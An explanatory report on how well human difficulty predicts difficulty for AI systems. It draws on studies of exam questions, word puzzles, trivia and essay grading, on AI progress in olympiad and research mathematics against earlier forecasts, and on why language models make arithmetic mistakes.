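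Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had better human data in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*. Their 667 questions from the United States medical licensing exam had each been tested on more than 300 medical students. They also used reading questions from Cambridge English exams, and reading and mathematics questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. When they asked 21 models to estimate how hard each question was for students, the average ρ between estimated and actual difficulty was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for medicine to 0.41 for SAT mathematics. They also fitted a Rasch model to the models' own right and wrong answers, and the resulting difficulties matched the students' even less well than the estimates did.

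More than 300 medical students answered each question, so random error in their scores can't explain such a weak match between human and model difficulty. The difficulty ranking for models is less certain. Many questions that were hard for students were very easy for the models, and when nearly every model answers a question correctly, its place in the ranking is hard to determine.

The largest sample of people comes from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee. Players make as many words as they can from seven letters, always including one required letter. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, took 58 daily puzzles with success rates from 10,000 players each, and tested 39 combinations of model and settings. Human and machine difficulty had a ρ between 0.28 and 0.42, depending on the model. Some of the gaps on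 single words were enormous:

| Word | Players who found it | Model attempts that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| data | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| papa | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| annotation | 86.1% | 96.6% |
| illicit | 84.3% | 98.3% |

The models certainly know these words. Tuck and Verma suspect that unusual letter patterns, such as doubled consonants, made the models less likely to produce them. The contrast with the human players is real, but a fairer comparison would narrow it. The players could consult a table of the remaining words by first letter and length, while the models wrote a single list without hints. Also, 30 of the 39 combinations used Qwen models, which normally missed most words; the best of them found only 23 percent of the full list.

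People and language models also differ in which schoolwork they find hard to grade. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short written answers. Hardy measured each question's human difficulty by how closely human graders agreed with one another, and found no detectable effect of this difficulty on how closely the models agreed with people. Some of the questions that people graded most consistently were among the hardest for the models. The estimated effect was 0.00, but the 890 results covered only ten questions, so the 95 percent interval ran from −0.27 to 0.28, which leaves room for a modest relationship in either direction. Disagreement between graders may also reflect a vague marking scheme more than a demanding task.

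On trivia, people and models seem to differ both in which questions they find hard and in how their accuracy changes with the level of difficulty. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 open-weight models on 8,640 French quiz questions covering 288 topics. All 30 correctly answered a question about the diameter of the golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss receives in *The Hunger Games*. Most people would probably expect the reverse. Mosolova and Seddah then gave five French speakers the questions from the six topics on which the models did worst. The people's accuracy fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models' accuracy at every level stayed close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

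The models' flat line results partly from how the researchers chose the topics. Topics with very low average scores can't have high scores on their beginner questions, so choosing the worst six nearly guaranteed a flat line. Choosing topics where the models were weak also gave the people an advantage. The contrast would be more convincing if the researchers had chosen topics without looking at either group's scores. Still, it has a plausible explanation. A person who knows little about a subject has usually picked up its best-known facts, whereas a model may have seen too little text about it to get even those right.

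### Mistakes on easy questions

A model can be unreliable on easy questions even when human difficulty and machine difficulty are strongly correlated. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reorganizing information. Questions that were easier for people were generally easier for the models too. But as models became larger and had more training to follow instructions, they improved on hard questions without becoming dependable on easy ones. Users still had to check the answers at every level of difficulty. The newer models were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where older ones had avoided the question.

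Later models have changed this considerably. On the Dutch puzzles that all three people solved, GPT-4.1 made mistakes 21 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 5 percent, a drop of more than three quarters. On the puzzles that no one solved, the rate fell from 69 percent to 27 percent, a drop of about three fifths. A failure rate of one in twenty is still high for questions that all three people got right, so the earlier warning still partly applies.

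*RIDE* reworded mathematics problems, for example by paraphrasing them or adding distracting information. Model accuracy dropped by 11.4 percent on easy problems and 12.9 percent on medium ones. The paper assumed that the changes would make no difference to people but didn't test this with human solvers, and distracting information may well make problems harder for them too. But if the assumption is roughly right, a problem can become harder for a machine while its human difficulty stays the same.

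### Why measured correlations can mislead

Random error makes two rankings look less alike than they are. Suppose that each measured difficulty is the true difficulty plus an error unrelated to anything else. The errors don't change how much the two true difficulties vary together, but they add to the spread of each measure. A correlation divides the first quantity by the second, so it shrinks:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

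Here R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the human and machine measures, meaning the share of each measure's variation that comes from real differences between questions. If the true correlation is 0.7 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, the measured correlation will be 0.7 × √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.485. The formula is exact for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the values themselves, and approximate for ρ.

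A reliability of 0.6 is realistic for a small human sample. The human scores in the Dutch study have about that reliability, judging by how many puzzles had zero, one, two or three correct answers. With 10,000 people, reliability is close to 1, so error in the human scores can't explain the low Spelling Bee correlations.

A narrow range of difficulty has a similar effect. Height predicts success at basketball in the general population, but much less among professionals, who are nearly all tall. For Pearson's r, if a test contains questions with only a fraction k of the full spread in human difficulty, the correlation becomes

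r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

assuming that the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it. Halving the spread turns a correlation of 0.7 into 0.44. Test makers often narrow the range on purpose. Van Noord and Voors removed puzzles with obscure clues and puzzles that a single clue would give away, which made for a better test but probably lowered the correlation.

Ceiling effects are a more severe version of the same problem. Six of the 23 models in *RIDE* solved every AMC problem, so their results can't show which of those problems was hardest. Amouyal and colleagues saw the effect when they paired each confusing sentence with a plain version. Mid-strength models did better on the plain version, as people do. The human pattern disappeared among the weakest models, which failed on both versions, and among the strongest, which often succeeded on both.

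The same limit may have affected a study of story analogies. In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025) asked four models which of two stories best matched the causes and effects in a third. They repeated each of 18 problems 100 times and compared the models' accuracy with people's. Only GPT-4o-mini's accuracy across the problems correlated significantly with people's (r = 0.53), although larger models scored higher overall. When the models first wrote themselves hints, all four became more accurate, but the correlation fell for three of them. Inani and colleagues think a ceiling effect may explain the drop. The one significant result is weak evidence, because the study calculated eight correlations. If these were independent, at least one that strong would appear by chance about 18 percent of the time.

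All-or-nothing scoring also limits how high ρ can be. If a model either finds a Spelling Bee word or misses it, the words form two large groups of ties, which can't match a full human ranking. For a model that finds a share p of the words, the highest possible ρ is about √(3p(1 − p)). GPT-5-mini found 68 percent, so its limit would be 0.81. Its actual ρ was 0.41, about half that.

Some research choices raise correlations instead. One is reporting the best result from many models, as with o4-mini's 0.93. Another is averaging many questions into one score per task, because the errors on single questions partly cancel out. El Assadi and colleagues compared such averages, so their 0.52 isn't directly comparable with the 0.28 to 0.42 that Tuck and Verma found for single words.

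### Within one kind of task and across kinds

The mixed results might follow the same pattern as the invented ranking of chores and desk work, where people and AI systems agree on the order of difficulty within each kind of task but not across kinds. For example, garden-path sentences might all be unusually hard for models but still have the same order of difficulty as they do for people.

The sentence experiment supports this. Amouyal and colleagues report that the correlation was higher within the garden-path types and within the other types than across all seven. For GPT-5, the figures in the table give a ρ of 0.95 for the four garden-path types and 1 for the other three, compared with 0.68 overall. The test is small, though. Three items can be ordered in only six ways, so a perfect match has a one-in-six chance of occurring by luck.

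The trivia results show the same pattern. Mosolova and Seddah's models averaged 60 percent on beginner questions, 52 percent on intermediate ones and 48 percent on expert ones. Each topic has questions at all three levels, so this is mostly a comparison within topics, and the human labels matched the order of difficulty for the models. Between topics, the models were strong on history and geography and weak on music, films and news. But the human scores cover only twelve topics and five people, too few to tell how a typical person would rank the topics.

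Other results show that human difficulty can be a poor guide to machine difficulty even among questions of the same kind. The Spelling Bee is a single kind of task with excellent human data, yet its correlations are low. The medical licensing questions also come from one exam, and they gave the weakest match between the models' estimates and the students' results.

Comparing figures from separate studies can't settle the matter, because questions within a single kind of task usually vary less in difficulty, which lowers the correlation between human and machine difficulty. A proper test would give many people and many models the same large set of questions from several kinds of task, then compare the correlations after correcting for reliability and range of difficulty. The sentence study comes closest, but it covers only seven types.

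Forecasters can more safely use human difficulty to order tasks of the same type than to compare different types. If a model has mastered one mathematics contest, it is reasonable to guess that it will master a harder contest of the same type later. Human difficulty is much weaker evidence of whether a model will master a mathematics contest before or after a quiz on popular music. None of these studies included physical tasks, and they measured human difficulty by success rates, labels or agreement between graders, not by the time people need. They therefore can't show whether people's sense that laundry is easier than algebra is any guide to machine difficulty.

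## Why did AI master olympiad and research mathematics earlier than forecast?

Forecasters gave unusually precise odds that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Contestants attempt six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for each set of three. Each problem is worth seven points, and a right answer without a proof earns one point at most. In 2025, 67 of the 630 contestants won gold, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

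### The odds on a gold medal

In 2022, 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance to the olympiad gold-medal result that AI achieved in July 2025, and the domain experts gave it 8.6 percent.

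Both groups also underestimated AI on three other tests: MATH (contest problems with short answers), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The superforecasters had put the chances of the scores AI achieved at 7 to 20 percent, and the experts had put them at 21 to 44 percent. MMLU and QuALITY aren't mainly about mathematics, so part of the error over the IMO came from underestimating language models in general.

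In November 2021, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about the same milestone. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that, for at least one contest from 2022 to 2025, an AI built beforehand could win gold. He put Yudkowsky's figure at 16 percent. Some readers thought both were too low. One gave 30 percent, and another believed most people working in deep learning would go above 16. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the probability was 58 percent before one reader bet it down to 40.

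In March 2021, the forecasting website Metaculus opened a stricter question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which required the winning AI to be open source. When 281 people had answered, the median was July 2026, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2025 to October 2028. Forecasters can revise their answers at any time, so this median may be weak evidence of what they thought in 2021.

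Language models still beat forecasts made only weeks before the contest. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* gave AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's specialized proof system, a 70 percent chance of gold. It gave a 60 percent chance that one of the general-purpose language models would solve three problems, but only a 5 percent chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6, usually the hardest of each day, or find a creative solution.

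### From no points to full marks

No AI system could earn a single point at the IMO in 2023, according to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025). A year later, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry came within one point of gold. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems then needed two to three days of computation. In July 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the contest's coordinators gave it 35 of 42 points for five complete solutions. OpenAI's model solved the same five problems.

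Willison noted that only 6 of the 630 contestants fully solved the remaining problem. At the 2026 contest, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu solved all six problems. Seven of the 666 human contestants did the same, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

AI's success on the Putnam followed within months of the first IMO gold, with DeepSeek's result on the 2024 exam. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's AxiomProver solved all 12 problems on the next exam, held in December 2025. It solved eight within the exam time, for at most 80 points, and the other four over the following days. The best of 4,335 students scored 110, and the median score was 2, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). AxiomProver therefore needed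 the extra time to beat the best student.

Research results came next. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane, which goes back to a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. On October 6 the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63 percent of these problems were fully solved, and another 27 percent were solved in special cases.

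One of the 372 was the computer scientist Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a puzzle with many rules, each linking two unknowns so that choosing a value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

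This affects many practical-sounding problems, such as dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Standard methods find a division close to the best. If the conjecture holds, reliably finding even a slightly better one is NP-hard too.

The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Moshkovitz's first reactions to the AI's version. The AI's proof relies on a "completely new bizarre code", built recursively, that resembles neither of the two codes Moshkovitz would have expected. Moshkovitz found the paper too badly written to read without AI help. Apparently nobody yet understood the proof, but a computer had already checked it.

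### Checking answers and checking proofs

Much of this progress came from training with verifiable rewards. Suppose a model writes 64 solutions to a contest problem and three reach the correct answer. The training procedure makes the steps in those three more probable and the steps in the others less probable. It needs only the problem and its answer, so nobody has to write out a solution. It fails when all 64 attempts are wrong, because there is no correct attempt to reinforce. Mathematics suits this method because it has written problems at every level from primary school upward, so there are some that a model at any stage of training solves occasionally.

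But a correct final answer doesn't guarantee a correct argument. The model may have guessed 117, or made two mistakes that canceled out. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI noted that language models were weak at proofs because their training relied heavily on short answers.

Proof languages such as Lean offer a way around this. In Lean, the theorem and its proof are computer code. As Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* explains, the Lean compiler either confirms the proof or points out the errors. Any theorem written in Lean can therefore supply a verifiable reward, even if it has no numerical answer. A person still has to check that the code states the intended theorem, but this takes far less work than checking the proof. For one of the October results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, Leech and colleagues counted nine lines of formal statement for a 199-page paper.

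This certainty requires longer proofs. One Putnam problem was to find which pattern of rises and falls occurs in the most orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. Axiom's mathematicians and AxiomProver both approached it by cutting each ordering at its largest or smallest number and counting the pieces. A person can sketch the argument in a couple of paragraphs, but the Lean version took 2,054 lines and 518 minutes because it had to cover every special case.

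Lean can't be the whole explanation, since *The Shape of Math To Come* reports that roughly half of the systems with gold-level scores in 2025 worked purely in natural language. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* says that three people at OpenAI set out only a few months before the contest to train a model to think for hours and write proofs. No compiler can check proofs in English, but mathematicians agree closely on what makes a proof valid, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) suggests that models can perhaps learn such standards too. Automatic proof checking therefore helped greatly but wasn't necessary for contest problems.

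### Many attempts and a large written record

A system can also try a problem many times and submit only its best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A system with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 81 percent chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. It must then recognize which solution is correct. Lean does this reliably, and language models can do it fairly well by criticizing their own work. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), a small model scored 21 points on the 2025 IMO when it answered directly and 35, the gold threshold, with extra search and self-correction.

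Repeated attempts don't help if a model has almost no chance of solving the problem. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o4-mini one hard combinatorics problem from 2024 100 times, and the model failed every time. But more attempts do make a model more reliable on problems at the edge of its ability, which may be enough to raise its score from bronze to gold.

Language models are also trained on nearly everything that mathematicians have published. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, by the computer scientist Henry Yuen, describes a quantum computing theorem that Yuen proved in a weak form in 2016. An OpenAI system proved the strong form in 2026, starting from Yuen's paper and adding techniques that Yuen thought specialists in two other areas of mathematics probably knew between them. A person would have needed years of study in those areas or a chance meeting with the right colleague.

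The obstacles that make such work hard for people therefore hinder these systems much less. A student's memory and training limit which methods come to mind, while a language model can draw on the literature of every field. Stamina is also less of a constraint. One of Axiom's mathematicians had the right idea for the last problem of the Putnam's morning session but couldn't complete the proof. AxiomProver finished it in five hours with a clumsy calculation that no person would have chosen to write out. Leech and colleagues report that the October research results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation each.

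### Why forecasters expected it later

Christiano's reasons had little to do with human difficulty. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* says that few people had invested in theorem proving, so there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Christiano also thought that some problems that are hard for people, such as inequalities in three variables and much of geometry, were easy for machines. Human difficulty may have influenced the first estimate of below 4 percent, but Christiano raised it to 8 percent by thinking about machines, after looking at real IMO problems and medal thresholds.

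Christiano was more confident that AI would fail to solve the hardest problems, especially unusual ones that fit no standard method. Christiano gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem at any of the four contests, and set a rule in advance for choosing that problem. The rule picks problem 3 in 2024 and problem 6 in 2025, and no system solved either during those contests. Christiano was therefore right about the hardest problems but wrong about the medal, which didn't require solving them.

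Other doubts were practical. Yudkowsky worried that the open-source condition could rule out a capable system for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Commenters on the Manifold question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* said that the organizers might choose problems to defeat AI, that leading companies might not invest in the contest, and that a model might already have seen the solutions in training. The doubt about investment was reasonable in 2021 but out of date by 2025. By then there was a $10 million prize for the first AI at gold-medal level (*CombiBench*, 2025), and Google and OpenAI were competing to reach that level.

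The doubt about creativity comes more from using human difficulty as a guide. People often need an original idea to solve an olympiad problem, so it is natural to expect that a machine will too. In its essay, Epoch AI avoided that mistake for AlphaProof, noting that the gold threshold depends only on how people score and that a system could reach it by grinding through problems that people solve with insight. But for language models, it counted a lack of creativity as a reason to doubt that they would solve the harder problems. Epoch AI later judged that none of the five solved problems had required much creativity.

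It is harder to tell why the superforecasters gave the lowest forecast, 2.3 percent, because the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives their probabilities without their reasons. They may have relied on the contest's reputation for being hard for people, but they were also too pessimistic about reading comprehension, which most people find much easier. Human difficulty is a possible explanation but not the only one, as with the 2016 survey's date of 2051 for the Putnam.

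### Does human difficulty work better within mathematics?

Human difficulty was a good guide to the order in which AI mastered different levels of math contest. A statement announcing OpenAI's result, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, listed four tests that models had mastered in turn. Top human performers need about 0.1 minutes for a grade-school word problem, 1 minute for a MATH problem, 10 for an AIME problem and 100 for an IMO problem. The two orders matched exactly, though OpenAI chose the four examples after the fact.

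Machine difficulty follows human difficulty less closely on individual problems. For the 2024 contest, the table shows roughly how many contestants solved each problem, according to Epoch AI. For 2025, it shows difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale from 5 to 50.

| Problem | Contestants who solved it, 2024 | Google's systems, 2024 | Chen's rating, 2025 | Google and OpenAI, 2025 |
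|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most | Solved | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | About a third | Solved | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Very few | Failed | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Most | Solved | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | About a third | Failed | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Very few | Solved | 50 | Failed |

The rank correlation (ρ) between human and machine difficulty is 0.43 for the 2024 problems and 0.66 for the 2025 problems. The 2025 value is the highest possible when a system fails on only one problem, but a single failure would fall on the hardest problem by chance one time in six. Both values are higher than the 0.13 for the ten survey milestones. However, six problems a year are too few to establish that human difficulty is a better guide to machine difficulty within mathematics.

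The exceptions have identifiable causes. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no contestant did, by applying the given condition repeatedly in a long case analysis. It failed on problem 5, which was easier for people but couldn't be solved this way. The easiest problem for people in 2025 required them to see that a triangle of points stays a triangle when one side is removed. A person can see this in a sketch, but the two gold-level models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove it. Epoch AI reports that no publicly available model solved the problem in an independent test, although one solved the much harder problem 3.

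By late 2026 contest problems were too easy to show such differences between the best systems. Open research problems could still show them, and human difficulty seems to have been a poor guide to machine difficulty on those problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems for the October release and obtained results on 372, or 9 percent. According to Leech and colleagues, the proofs covered 90 problems, or 18 percent, on a list of the 500 most important in mathematics. If famous problems were harder for machines, the rate would probably be lower among the 500. But AI systems compiled that list, importance is only a rough stand-in for difficulty, and famous problems have a larger literature for a model to draw on.

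That attempt left about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems unsolved. The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026) reported that none of the results released on October 6 settled a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven questions with a million-dollar prize each.

Writing a proof that people can follow also remained difficult, as Moshkovitz found. This skill is more ordinary than proving the Unique Games Conjecture, but a compiler can't grade it. Axiom points to another difference between contests and research. A contest supplies the statement to prove, but a researcher often has to decide which definitions to introduce and which theory to build. Lean can't check whether a definition was worth introducing, only whether a theorem follows from it.

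## Why do language models make arithmetic mistakes when computers do not?

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the olympiad in 2025, but models released the same year still made addition mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers got longer, and most models made some errors at 20 digits. A pocket calculator from the 1970s correctly adds numbers that fit on its display.

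### The calculator intuition

Many people expect an AI system to be good at exact computation because it is a computer program. This belief, the calculator intuition, comes from experience with a different kind of machine, not from judging by human difficulty.

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective, and that making a task seem more objective increased their trust. The researchers ran four online lab studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. The results concern algorithms in general, though, and an objective task need not involve arithmetic.

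*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) provides more direct evidence. It studies how people's expectations of a language model change after they see it answer a question. One participant explained an expectation with the words "This question is just math, it should know". This single remark shows that some people reason this way, but not how many.

People are also more likely to rely on algorithms as tasks become harder, according to the University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans*. That makes sense with a calculator, which is as reliable on a long sum as on a short one, but it is risky with a language model working without tools, because its accuracy tends to fall as the numbers get longer.

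### What the processor is computing

A chip that multiplies 347 by 862 gets 299,114 every time. But when someone types "347 × 862" into a chatbot, the program replaces each token with a long list of numbers and runs these lists through billions of multiplications to predict the next token. Nothing in the network sends 347 and 862 themselves to the chip's multiplier.

The chip carries out these billions of multiplications reliably, but 347 × 862 isn't one of them. The chatbot gives the right answer only if training has adjusted the network so that the tokens for 299,114 are the most probable. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) makes the same point about the company's model Claude, which "wasn't designed as a calculator" and learned from text.

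### How a trained network adds two small numbers

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) partly traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The paper found two parallel routes. One is approximate and combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits and works like a memorized table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

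The same table entry is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model predicts that year partly by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of calculating. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it got the answer.

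Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at how three smaller models store numbers. They found that a number a is represented roughly by its size together with

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair gives a position on a dial that completes one turn every T numbers. On the 10-number dial, 36 is 0.6 of a turn from the top and 59 is 0.9. These add up to 1.5 turns, which points to 5, the last digit of the answer. On the 100-number dial, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95, which points to 95.

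Neighboring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart on the 100-number dial, so a slight error turns 95 into 94 or 96. They are 36 degrees apart on the ten-number dial, so the last digit is much less likely to be wrong. This fits well with the approximate and exact routes in Claude.

To test whether a model called GPT-J used the dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it one sum and inserted their reconstruction of a number from another sum. This pushed the model toward the other sum's answer 86 percent as strongly as inserting the model's own internal values did. The figure was 66 percent for multiplying by 1.5, so the dials explain multiplication less well. The three models' accuracy on sums of numbers below 100 ranged from 77 to 98 percent.

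Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe how language models do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, one unit in the Llama 3 8B network responds to any subtraction with an answer between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range a more likely answer. Other units respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each adds a little support for 158, and together they usually make it the model's answer. Disabling all the units for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. When the model got a problem wrong, many rules still applied, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker than on problems it got right.

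These accounts are compatible, since the dials concern how a network stores numbers and the heuristics concern what it does with them. But they cover small or older models and mostly small numbers, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. These networks fairly clearly don't run the school procedure internally, but we know much less about how the largest current models add.

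### Long numbers

Long addition requires lining up the digits and carrying, and both cause mistakes. When Bie and colleagues told models to write just the answer, two types of error explained 88 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 63 percent of GPT-5's and 92 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the first, the model added the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. In the second, it carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from one that added up to 10.

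Tokenization explains some of the shifting errors. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. But models that receive one digit at a time made more shifting errors overall, so uneven groups can't be the only cause.

Carrying is difficult for a model partly because it writes its answer from left to right. For example, 4,567 + 5,432 is 9,999, but 4,567 + 5,433 is 10,000, so a change to the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer. A person starts at the right and handles each carry in turn, but a model that writes only the answer must account for all the carries before it writes the first digit.

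The sums that are hardest for a model aren't always the ones a person would expect. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested written-out addition at three stages of a model's training. Accuracy was 97 to 100 percent on sums where a carry runs through every digit, but 66 to 74 percent on sums that look as if they will produce a long chain of carries but don't. A person working column by column would probably find the second kind no harder.

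*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being multiplied, and that the first digit can often be guessed from their first digits. The middle digits depend on many partial products and carries, so a model can give an answer that looks plausible but is wrong in the middle.

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reports errors of this kind in small models that had to answer immediately. Qwen3.5-2B got 56 percent of 16,991 multiplications right, but its wrong answers were off by an average of only 1.1 percent. When the tens digit was wrong, it was still correctly odd or even 93 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent expected by chance. This would make sense if the model tracked whether the digit was odd or even separately from its exact value. Models from Google and Meta didn't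 show this pattern, so it isn't general.

### How small errors add up

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 single-digit products. If each has a chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all n products are right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Digits in each number | Single-digit products | All right if each is 99% reliable | All right if each is 99.9% reliable |
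|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 91% | 99% |
| 4 | 16 | 85% | 98% |
| 10 | 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 20 | 400 | 2% | 67% |

These figures are optimistic because they leave out the additions. Performance on long problems can also improve quickly as the error rate falls. If a model makes a mistake on each step with a small probability p, it has an even chance of completing about 0.69/p steps without one, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows ten times as many steps. A model that fails nearly every 20-digit multiplication may therefore be closer to success than a forecaster would expect, because it only needs to make the same small mistakes less often.

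Bie and colleagues tested the formula on addition. They chose problems with exactly 15 columns where a carry was a close call, and recorded how many of those columns each model got right before its first carrying error. The results were often close to what independent errors would produce, especially for Google's Gemma 3 27B. But several models made fewer mistakes at the last such column than the formula predicts.

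The formula fits early results on multiplication badly. According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-4 in early 2023 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time and four-digit numbers 4 percent of the time. Multiplying three-digit numbers by the school method takes nine single-digit products. If these were equally reliable and caused all the errors, each would be right about 94 percent of the time, and accuracy on four-digit numbers, which take sixteen products, would be 39 percent. The much steeper drop suggests that GPT-4 wasn't using the school method with occasional slips.

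Even a low error rate falls short of what people expect from a calculator. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) measures a model's "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which it makes no mistakes. A model that is 99 percent accurate on the 100 products from 1 × 1 to 10 × 10 will make one mistake on average, and a single mistake puts its horizon below 10. Reliability on simple questions remains a weakness more generally. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time, and the best score was 92.4 percent (Rojas, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, 2026).

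### What written reasoning changes

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If the first token has to begin the final answer, all the carrying must fit into that computation. Writing out the steps spreads the work over many tokens and lets the model read its earlier results. To multiply 35 by 90, for example, it can write that 5 × 9 is 45, put down the 5, carry the 4, and add it to 3 × 9 to get 31. Joining 31 and 5 gives 315, and adding the zero from 90 to the end gives 3,150.

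A model can still make a mistake in any step it writes out. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) shows Qwen3-8B multiplying 62 by 79. It got the two partial products right, 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. After further training by trial and reward, the model got the sum right.

In 2023, writing out the steps didn't seem to be enough to prevent these mistakes. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, and it became nearly perfect on problem sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions gave the same pattern. They suggested that the network design behind language models might be inherently limited on such tasks. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) argued that the models still didn't truly understand multiplication, however much data developers used.

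Models trained to reason at length did much better. The table gives results from *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), which counted an answer as right if its first 15 significant digits were correct. The first figure in each cell is for little or no written reasoning, and the second is for the maximum.

| Model | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
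|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% → 98.4% | 14.2% → 97.8% | 6.6% → 91.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% → 92.4% | 20.2% → 63.6% | 16.4% → 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% → 91.0% | 20.6% → 42.2% | 21.8% → 48.0% |

By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 had each scored 35 out of 35 on *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test that goes up to the product of two nine-digit numbers. No model had solved that hardest problem in May 2025. With only 35 answers, a model that gets 8 percent of such problems wrong would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. Even so, forecasters who took the failures of 2023 as a lasting limit were wrong about numbers of this length.

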